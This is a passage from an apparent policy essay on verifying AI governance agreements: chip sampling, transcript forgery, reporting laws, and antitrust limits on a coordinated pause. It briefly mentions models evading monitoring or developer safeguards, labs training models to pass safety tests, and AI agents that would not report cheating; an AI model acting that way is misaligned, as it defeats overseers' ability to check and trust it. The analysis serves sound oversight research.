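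Inspectors need to visit surprisingly few chips. Let *u* be the share of a lab's chips that took part in a forbidden run, and *v* the chance that such a chip recorded a fingerprint during it. Inspectors who check *s* chips miss the run with probability

(1 − *u* × *v*)^*s*.

Suppose a lab owns a million H100s and spends a month extending a training run 10²⁶ operations past the legal limit. At the speed Shavit assumes, this takes about 38,600 chips, so *u*, the share of the lab's chips used, is 0.039. If each chip records a fingerprint every ten days on average, *v*, the chance that a chip used in the run recorded at least one fingerprint that month, is 0.95. Inspectors who check 62 of the million chips then have a 90 percent chance of catching the run.

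Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors could find any run of 10²⁵ operations among ten million advanced chips worldwide within a month of its end, again with 90 percent probability. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit set the 90 percent as a target in the formula, and nobody has measured a detection rate in a working data center. Shavit also assumed that inspectors know about every chip and that a single fingerprint from a forbidden run is enough to prove the violation.

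The second assumption fails if the developer can forge a transcript. Shavit borrowed the idea of repeating short stretches of training from a 2021 method for proving who had trained a model, and other researchers have since found ways to fool that method. An inspector's task is harder, because the forger has the real transcript to work from and might be willing to pay twice the cost of the run to hide it. Shavit therefore asks for a test that inspectors can run quickly and that a forger has only a tiny chance of passing without spending an impractical amount of computing time. Whether such a test exists is an open question.

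Inspectors have an advantage because the developer must hand over the training transcript before knowing how they will check it. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. Developers could also record a fingerprint of their settings and data before training begins, when they can't yet predict the model snapshot that a chip will record. But it isn't obvious how to do this for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces the training data during training. This gap was small in 2023 but is large now because labs get so much of their models' ability from reinforcement learning.

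Some chips would also fall outside the scheme. Shavit found no simple way to distinguish training from other work that AI chips can do, such as climate simulations, so owners would have to exempt some of their chips at first. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023 may lack the necessary security features.

### Methods, data and safety tests

A genuine transcript would let inspectors check much more than the size of a run. They could measure how much of the training used reinforcement learning, or search the data for code that exploits security flaws. The draft treaty goes further by requiring developers to show inspectors all their code and data before any run above 10²² operations. The code could use only techniques on an approved list, and one American and one Chinese inspector would have to be present and give written approval.

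This might stop a lab from using a method that everyone already knows is forbidden. An important new idea would be harder to catch, because it may amount to a few lines of code or an unusual choice of data, and inspectors would have to recognize that it matters. They would also need to understand the newest methods as well as the lab does, and anyone with that knowledge is valuable to the lab's competitors.

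Safety tests are easier to verify in one respect, because an outsider can repeat them. Inspectors could take a fingerprint of the model, run the agreed tests on it, and later check that the model being sold has the same fingerprint. Baker and colleagues treat this as a basic verification task, and their example is a test of how much a model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction.

Repeating a test shows that the lab reported its score correctly, but not that the test was good or that the lab hadn't trained the model specifically to pass it. Similarly, Baker and colleagues point out that a lab can comply perfectly with any technical rule while the danger the rule was meant to address remains.

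### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic publishes figures on its own research that separate work in which AI collaborates with people from work that AI leads. The Korean summary *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026) reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. Chip logs could not confirm this number, because someone has to read internal records and judge who made the important decisions.

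Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR analyzed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that progress has sped up but attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's estimate of 80 percent. The paper models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes the work of AI. If a lab doubles both its effective labor and its research compute, progress also doubles. An analyst who overlooked the extra compute would conclude that labor had grown 3.5-fold, and would greatly overestimate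 AI's contribution.

More access might not settle the disagreement. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about its meaning. Keohane was mainly concerned with facts that one party knows and the others don't. Here the lab itself may not know the answer, so an agreement that depended on this measure would need a rule for who decides when experts disagree.

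The result also undermines part of the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues accepted chips that only run existing models because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem capable enough to advance AI research much by themselves. They warned that checking what a running model is used for would be far harder than checking for training. By late 2026, Anthropic's research depended heavily on running models, so a data center that trains no models could still be speeding up AI development.

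### Why compute tells partners less each year

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic describing compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is still true, but the amount of compute used in a training run is becoming a less reliable indicator of what the finished model can do.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and tests on a single scale, so it can compare models that were never run on the same test. It then compares the rise in ability with training compute and finds that labs need around six times less compute each year to reach the same level.

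At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, which intelligence services might well overlook, could then train it in about a month instead of more than three years. To keep a 90 percent chance of catching a run that produces a model of equal ability, inspectors who sample chips would have to check about 376 of the million chips after one year and 2,260 after two. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold growth, under which the small cluster would need more than four months.

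A secret project would reach these speeds only if it knew the latest methods. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on training methods as well as large training runs, although they say restricting research is normally a bad idea. They believe their plan would have worked if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they say progress in AI could weaken it. They add that a country might still keep a project hidden when its own authorities search for chips, and that the plan wouldn't work against a new kind of AI that needed few chips.

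Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A reporting rule with that threshold would not have covered them. Kaplan also reports that better algorithms have contributed the most to recent gains, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high. So outsiders who can count chips fairly well have still misjudged how a lab divides them among its projects.

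Kaplan nevertheless regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since labs need it to test new ideas. Tadepalli favors limiting the total compute a lab spends on research rather than the compute used in single training runs. Such a limit would be harder to evade by training more efficiently, but inspectors would have to separate research from everything else a lab does, which is much harder than counting chips.

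### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's proposal would base limits partly on the model's abilities instead of its inputs. One measure of ability is perplexity, which is lower for better models. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. To calculate perplexity, a tester averages the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then reverses the sign. The result is called the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

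Pachocki argues that a modern model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict text, and that later techniques put it to use. Kaplan agrees that the measure is an excellent research tool, for example to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

Perplexity does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives examples comparing the loss of OpenAI models with their scores on an index of general capability.

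| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, though their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140.

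Kaplan also objects that labs could change their score by adjusting how they train a model or format the test, and that a limit would give them a reason to shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The limit might then make development riskier even if every lab respected it.

Since each lab calculates loss with its own code, Kaplan says only the trends are comparable. A neutral tester could fix this by running every model on the same fresh text. But the tester would need the version of each model from before reinforcement learning, which labs don't normally release, and proof that the product on sale was built from it.

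Anthropic would rather combine several measures that are closer to what people worry about, including a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up the lab's research. METR and Tadepalli disagree on the last of these, so a limit based on it would be very hard to enforce. Partners may have to choose between setting a precise limit and limiting something that matters more.

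### What people reveal

Keohane thought that leaky governments made better partners, and AI labs also reveal a lot through the people who work for them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, based partly on counts of names on published work. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 lists 1,135 contributors, for example, and a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek lists 199. Anthropic and xAI publish too little for such a count.

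Silence can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and inferred that they were working on a bomb. To detect similar signs, the draft treaty would provide for tracking where leading researchers work. If several well-known specialists in reinforcement learning left their jobs and no one could say what they were doing, there would be reason to ask questions.

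Baker and colleagues think governments could start whistleblower programs and interviews sooner than the other parts of their scheme, since neither requires new technology. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 78 percent when 150 people know and 18 percent when 20 know. David Luan, who led an Amazon research lab at the time, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute to develop a frontier model.

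Both figures are probably too high, because a lab that planned to cheat would choose people unlikely to talk. The number of people who need to know is also likely to fall as AI does more of the research. A team of 20 with thousands of AI agents might do what once took 150 engineers, and inspectors could not expect the agents to report cheating. Inspectors can use human sources now, but these sources may become less useful at about the same time as compute does.

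Whistleblowers also reveal more about some countries than others. An American engineer who reports a violation can talk to journalists, but risks a career and perhaps a lawsuit, depending on legal protections. An engineer in a Chinese military facility risks much more. The proposed treaty would offer informants and their families asylum and void any contract that forbids them to speak. Scher and colleagues hesitate over paying informants, since a government might see that as bribing its citizens to betray it. If people remain freer to talk in one country than in the other, the more closed government would have to accept more inspection of its hardware to be equally believable.

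### What secrecy costs

Every check that goes beyond counting chips exposes something a lab wants to keep secret. To limit this exposure, Shavit proposes a small trusted cluster, a set of computers that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection. The developer loads its real data and model there, and the computers check them against the fingerprints and rerun the chosen stretches of training. The inspectors learn only whether the run passed. That result reveals little about the lab's capabilities, so it also avoids the danger of disclosure described in the models of AI races.

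Both sides would still have to trust the equipment. A device that reads the traffic between chips could be ideal for stealing a model, and a chip from a rival's supplier might contain a hidden flaw. Baker and colleagues want both parties to examine every device and, if a device can also shut chips down, more than one party to approve any action. They warn that careless verification could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs the system.

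Governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors in, especially where military or intelligence agencies share a data center. Shavit suggests taking the selected chips to a neutral site, after removing the parts that store data. The draft treaty would allow more automated checks and fewer visits at sensitive sites, although Scher and colleagues admit that other members might find this unfair. One precedent for limited access is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving former missile factories, but not go inside the factories.

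The treaty also provides for challenge inspections, in which members demand entry to a suspicious site within 24 hours. These require the consent of the whole executive council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence services, and others could take a veto as a sign of guilt. But a veto would be weaker evidence than an inspection's findings, and a government could always say that it was protecting military secrets.

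Asking for less access may sometimes produce more compliance. Shavit observes from the history of arms control that the strictest possible verification can make countries less likely to comply. Shavit also notes that developers would accept a 1 percent increase in training costs much more readily than a 20 percent one. Verification is easier among labs under a single government, because a regulator could run the trusted cluster and punish anyone who leaked from it.

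## Reporting rules, lab-to-lab agreements and antitrust law

Few of the technical checks that researchers have designed are in use, but AI labs already write many reports about their models. Europe and California require some of these reports, New York will do so from January 2027, and labs publish or exchange others voluntarily. Keohane would expect common rules like these to lower transaction costs, the effort and expense of finding partners, negotiating and running an agreement, and they probably do for routine reporting. But American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, and its limits are strictest for the joint slowdown that several labs say they want.

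### What the rules make labs disclose

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk," and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Labs that sign the code promise to write a safety framework, give the AI Office a report on each model and meet fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. Signing is voluntary, but labs must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

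California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and places most duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and a transparency report on each new model, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), they must also send that office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

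The other two arrangements are voluntary. The OECD publishes labs' answers to a common questionnaire, which is based on a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed on in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Felstead notes that very little is public about how this sharing works.

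| Rules | What a lab discloses | Who receives it | Deadline for incidents | Maximum penalty | What rivals see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, technical documents on request | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Little, since officials must protect trade secrets |
| EU code of practice | Safety framework, report on each model, incidents | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None of its own | Summaries, where labs publish them |
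| SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incidents, internal-use risks | The public, but the state alone for incidents and internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation | Published documents, yearly anonymized incident summaries |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework, incidents | The public, and a new state office for incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Published documents |
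| OECD framework | Answers about risk management and governance | The public | None | None | Everything |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats, worrying capabilities | Other member companies | None made public | None made public | Whatever members choose to share |

Governments therefore learn about incidents that rival labs do not. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the state's first anonymized summary is due by January 2027. A lab that discovers a dangerous flaw in February 2026 could comply fully with California's law while its competitors wait most of a year for any indication of the flaw. The Forum's agreement is the only one designed for labs to warn one another directly.

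The definition of an incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards counts too, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But an AI agent that gets into another company's computers and injures nobody may not count unless it deceived its developer or the damage was catastrophic, which in California means more than $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

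California's compute threshold may also exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 models, depending on how the state counts computation that went into earlier versions. Europe's lower threshold is more likely to cover them.

Penalties differ even more than thresholds do. A lab with $40 billion in yearly revenue risks a fine of up to $1.2 billion in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. Suppose hiding an incident would save the lab $20 million in sales. California's fine alone could not deter it, even if the state always found out. Europe's maximum fine would deter it if the Commission had more than a one-in-sixty chance of finding out. Actual fines may be far below the maximum, but the lab would also lose some customers if it were caught.

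### Who can check a lab's own account

Labs write all these reports themselves. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and it can request access to the source code if needed. This is verification in the strict sense, because the result doesn't depend on the lab's word. How much it achieves will depend on whether the AI Office can hire people who understand the newest models.

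California relies more on developers' honesty. Its law forbids them to lie about catastrophic risks or about how well they follow their own frameworks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The attorney general can sue over a false statement, but no state inspector tests the model beforehand. Labs must describe the role of any outside assessors, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A lab that used none can comply by saying so.

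The ban on lying nevertheless gives published reports some of the value of a car dealer's guarantee. A company that reports a safety test it never ran takes a legal risk that it would not take by making the same claim in a blog post. This risk can also encourage labs to write vague frameworks, which are easier to keep than precise ones. If a lab promises only to "consider" outside testing, its rivals have almost nothing to check.

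The quarterly summaries of internal use come closest to covering the practices that outsiders find hardest to see. But they summarize the lab's own assessments, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to staff who need to know, so other labs can't use them to check whether a competitor is keeping a promise.

Employees can fill part of this gap if the law protects them. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists stronger protection for employees who report AI safety violations. The law mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on a training team may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Large labs must give covered staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. The European Union protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees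 there rely on the state's general labor law.

These laws protect people who reveal illegal conduct or serious danger, and breaking a private promise to a competitor is not in itself either of those. If Lab A promised Lab B that it would postpone a training run and then started it anyway, an engineer at A who told B could be fired and sued over trade secrets. A lab-to-lab agreement would need its own protection for such people, perhaps a clause in which each lab gives up the right to punish staff who report a breach to an agreed outside body.

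California's law also creates a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud for AI research. The law does not make access to CalCompute depend on a company's reporting record, so the state does not use compute to enforce the reporting duties.

### One report for several readers

Common rules already save labs some work. Goodwin observes that developers can include the information California requires in a larger document, such as the system card that many labs publish with a new model. A lab can reuse the same test results for the European AI Office and the OECD questionnaire. California can also accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, so a future national standard would not necessarily require labs to report twice.

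The Frontier Model Forum saves the kind of negotiating work Keohane had in mind. Six companies would have to negotiate 15 separate confidentiality agreements to cover every pair. The Forum gives them one agreement and a permanent staff, and a seventh member would join that agreement instead of negotiating six more. Felstead thinks two labs dealing directly can go further, making binding commitments and sharing technical resources, and they could still use the Forum to agree on definitions.

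The number of separate rules works against these savings. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, predicted that a regime complex would govern AI. This would be "a collage of overlapping multilateral arrangements" with different members and purposes and no institution in charge of the rest. Climate policy already works this way, through treaties, scientific panels, development banks and coalitions of cities. The arrangements for labs are even messier, since they include American state laws and an industry group.

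The Carnegie paper describes advantages of specialized bodies, which can choose the members they need and start before governments agree on a treaty. The drawbacks are gaps, duplicated work and forum shopping, in which a dissatisfied party moves to a body that suits it better. A lab could, for example, answer the OECD's questionnaire at length, call itself transparent, and decline to sign the European code.

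Suppose someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and nobody is hurt. A lab that signed the European code has five days to report the theft, but California may not require a report at all. The lab's lawyers have to work through several definitions and deadlines, although its engineers investigate the theft only once. This is more a nuisance than an obstacle for a company with thousands of employees, but it could be a burden for a small newcomer, which is a good reason for California to reserve most duties for companies above the revenue threshold.

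Most of these savings and costs arise between a lab and a government, but Keohane's claim was about agreements among a regime's members. When those members are American companies, their agreements are subject to antitrust law.

### Safe exchanges and dangerous ones

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade." Courts usually condemn agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output *per se*, meaning without considering any justification. They judge most other agreements under the **rule of reason**, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

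Felstead thinks AI labs are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns by testing one another's models, sharing incident reports or building models together for safety evaluations. If Lab A tells Lab B about a prompt that gets past both labs' safeguards, B can fix the flaw without learning A's prices or launch plans.

Other agreements look like collusion even when their purpose is safety. To fund more testing, two labs might set a minimum price for their safest models. Or they might divide the market, with one serving businesses and the other consumers, so that neither has to duplicate the other's safety work. According to Felstead, a court could hold both agreements illegal per se, without weighing their safety benefits.

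The difficult cases involve information that serves both safety and business. Felstead warns that exchanging projected release dates or pricing plans can weaken competition even without an agreement. Access to an unreleased model can have the same effect, because a competitor may work out what its rival is about to sell. The most useful safety tests take place before release, so they reveal more commercial information than tests of a product already on sale.

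### Why a verified pause is the riskiest agreement

A promise to stop developing models restricts output almost by definition. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a plan that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the plan, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and tells the other labs, which stop work on similar models. All the labs resume work once the developer has dealt with the danger.

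The legal risk depends on what leads the labs to pause. If each lab decides independently to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute. If a statute orders them all to pause, obeying it is not a conspiracy. A contract among the labs to pause runs a considerable risk of being held illegal per se. Alaga and Schuett also describe an arrangement in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, which makes the separate contracts resemble a single agreement.

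Felstead points out that a pause needs clear commitments, notification, verification and penalties to hold, and that these features would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. The specificity that Keohane looks for in a rule would therefore be evidence against the labs. Companies can normally rely on courts to enforce their agreements, an advantage they have over states, but the labs could not, because judges do not enforce illegal restraints of trade.

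The labs also couldn't count on safety as a defense. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering endangers the public. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Frontier AI may be different, since the worst harms would fall on people who never bought anything from a lab. Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored pause more leniently for that reason, but a company's lawyers can't promise that it will.

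Even a public offer to cooperate can create antitrust risk. Anthropic has written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such reciprocity is central to Keohane's account of cooperation. In 2006, however, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of inviting a rival to collude by describing its pricing plans on a call with investors, and Valassis settled. A lab that conditionally offers to slow down has a far better purpose, but it also tells competitors what response it wants.

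Consumers have already sued over such statements. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers filed a proposed class action on 18 September 2026. They say the companies did most of their coordinating on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and leaders of the other three responded favorably in public. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a lab slowing down alone, or to labs asking the government for rules.

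Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint uses the companies' own words, including Amodei's remark that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" and Altman's reply that OpenAI need not wait for one. The plaintiffs will have to show more than similar conduct, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that rivals may watch and imitate one another without conspiring. But defending against such a suit costs a company money even if it wins. The suit also gives executives a reason to say less in public about their plans, which makes it harder for other labs to know what to expect.

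### Two labs and the next training run

Suppose Lab A and Lab B want to tell each other the date and size of their next training run, so that neither rushes its safety tests out of fear of a surprise. Lab A's run will start on 1 March, take 5 × 10²⁶ operations and use 100,000 H100 chips. It will last about two months at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

B can now work out that A won't have a finished model before May. B had planned to release its own in April because A might otherwise release first, but it now waits until June, which saves some expensive computing time. B may use the delay for more safety tests, or it may keep selling the old model. In either case, customers wait two months longer for the better model, although neither lab promised to delay.

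A court would probably apply the rule of reason to a bare exchange like this. In *Todd v. Exxon*, a 2001 case about oil companies that shared salary data, a federal appeals court considered how concentrated the market was and whether the information was recent, specific and public. Each factor weighs against the labs' exchange, because the market has few leading sellers and the information is private, precise and about the future. A court would also ask whether the labs could have protected their safety tests by revealing less.

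They could change the arrangement in several ways. Felstead's analysis suggests roughly this order of risk, from lowest to highest.

| Arrangement | What the rival learns | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| A law makes each lab report its run to a regulator | Nothing, unless the regulator publishes it | Little antitrust risk |
| An outside evaluator sees both plans and confirms only that each lab ran the agreed safety tests | Whether its partner kept its word | Defensible, if neither lab's result stops the other |
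| The labs swap dates and sizes privately | The rival's schedule | Probably the rule of reason, on unfavorable facts |
| The labs also promise to wait until a certain date or stay below a certain size | The schedule and the limit | Serious risk of per se condemnation |

Publishing the plans is harder to classify under antitrust law. Customers and rivals get the same information, but a prompt public reply from B could look like acceptance of an offer.

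Averaging two labs' figures would not hide them from each other. If an intermediary reported that A and B planned 8 × 10²⁶ operations in total, A could subtract its own 5 × 10²⁶ and learn B's figure. American antitrust agencies once had a policy for hospitals that treated surveys as safe if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and at least five hospitals contributed to each figure. The agencies withdrew the policy in 2023, but a total or average still needs more than two contributors to keep each one's figure from the others.

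The evaluator's version is also better for safety, because it confirms compliance without revealing to close rivals who is ahead. It reduces the legal risk much less if the labs want to limit the size of the training run, because the limit itself is the legal problem.

### Ways to make cooperation lawful

Antitrust agencies could explain in advance what they will tolerate. Until December 2024, the Department of Justice and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration among competitors, under which they presumed that a research project was lawful if at least three other independent efforts could substitute for it. With six frontier labs, a project between two might have qualified because four others would have remained. An effective regime needs all six, but a project that included them all could not have qualified. Felstead doubts that the old limits would help frontier labs and proposes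 a new safe harbor for safety research.

The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. Guidance would be quick to issue and easy to revise, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and a new administration could withdraw it.

Labs could also ask the Department of Justice for a **business review letter** on a specific plan. The department can reply that it does not intend to sue, reply that it will, or decline to say. Felstead considers requesting a letter more onerous than relying on general guidance, and even a favorable letter states only the department's present intention. The FTC offers advisory opinions, but labs may hesitate to show it their plans. Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the FTC opened an investigation into labs one day after the September 2026 accord.

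*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing routes leave labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. One route it examines is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which puts qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. For partners who notify the agencies, the Act also limits any damages to the actual harm, instead of three times that amount.

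The difference could be large. If 30 million subscribers pay $240 a year and a court finds that an agreement made the service 5 percent less valuable for one year, the harm is $360 million and the usual award would be three times that, or $1.08 billion. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so a pause would not qualify. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses with narrow safety triggers, a time limit and a transparent process that others can review.

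The act also covers organizations that develop standards, which might help the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. However, it protects only the organization, not the companies that take part.

Congress could instead exempt information sharing from antitrust law. It did so for cybersecurity threats in 2015, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for AI. The draft would let labs exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or reduce the risks of frontier models, while the agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. It would protect a warning about a dangerous flaw, but it is much less clear whether a promise to stop training counts as "assistance".

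The government could also bring the labs together. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can arrange voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and give the companies a defense against antitrust claims. The federal government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Such protection is limited to specified conduct, as the oil companies found in 1979. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute ordering all leading labs to pause at a given danger level, but nothing suggests that one is imminent.

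None of these American measures would settle the antitrust question in Europe, where the same labs sell their models. The European Union exempts some joint research from its antitrust rules, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent, and it does not exempt agreements to limit output.

### Safety as cover for a cartel

Opponents of an exemption point out that labs could use it to protect their position. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that companies that want both regulation and an exemption are "asking for barriers to entry." Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, and he may be more open to guidance, since he voted in 2024 against withdrawing the old guidelines. Senator Josh Hawley has ruled out supporting an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants'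 Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as broad, though Amodei's was narrow.

The suspicion is reasonable. A joint slowdown would cut costs for every participating lab and preserve the leader's advantage. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Amodei may be sincere, but an agreement would have the same effect on competitors whether or not he is. Outsiders would also struggle to judge the stated reason for a slowdown, because the labs that would benefit from delay hold much of the evidence that a model is dangerous.

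The experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption and favored guidance or review letters. One recalled a long history of "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications." Another objected to letting agencies trade off competition against safety, because people might then seek the same treatment for other social goals. The Chamber represents business, so opposition to an exemption is not limited to habitual critics of large companies.

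The details of an agreement can make it harder to abuse. An independent evaluator could decide when a pause begins, and the pause could end automatically unless a public body renews it. Labs that wanted only to protect their profits would probably resist an automatic end date, because they would lose their advantage when the pause ended. New companies should be able to join on terms they can afford. These safeguards reduce the risk of abuse but don't eliminate it, and each takes time to negotiate.

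### What the law does to transaction costs

Keohane's claim that regimes lower transaction costs holds fairly well for incident reports and safety tests. Labs have common forms, a standing forum and little antitrust risk. Overlapping rules waste some effort but don't prevent labs from sharing information. For limits on the pace of development, American law can reverse this effect and raise transaction costs.

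Under the earlier formula, legal risk can greatly increase the number of agreements needed to justify a formal framework. Without that risk, a framework that costs 30 to set up saves more than its setup cost from the sixth agreement if each agreement costs 10 outside it and 4 inside. An informal understanding leaves little evidence, while a formal agreement comes with written limits and verification that a plaintiff can use. If legal risk therefore adds 1 to the cost outside the framework and 6 to the cost inside, the costs become 11 and 10, and the framework does not do so until the thirty-first agreement. Labs that expect fewer than thirty agreements would do better with vague understandings, which nobody can verify.

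A government mandate removes the antitrust risk of a precise rule. The labs would still have to persuade legislators to adopt the mandate, but antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for a limit that they could not lawfully impose on themselves.

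## Case reports of AI labs making and keeping commitments

No statute yet requires the leading labs to slow down, so most of their safety promises are voluntary. Their record goes back to July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect model weights from theft and publish reports on what new models could do. Nine more companies joined later.

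*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies using only what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, but the company may guard its weights well and prefer not to describe how. Two years after the promise, outsiders still couldn't tell whether these companies had broken it or just hadn't disclosed what they were doing. The administration that had received the promises had also left office by then.

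Some breaches are easy to see, and the parties then argue about what the promise meant. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card (a summary of a model's tests and limits) until 16 April, and that first version was rather thin. Critics said Google had broken its promises to report on important new models. Google answered that the March version was experimental, although the public was already using it. In August, sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

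Anyone could see on the first day that the report was missing. The dispute was over whether an experimental version counts as a release. Two sugar refiners once had a similar dispute over the meaning of "free on board", but they could take it to the Sugar Institute and call witnesses. The labs had no such body, so Google's interpretation stood, and Google received little more than some bad publicity for the delay.

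### Two rivals test each other's models

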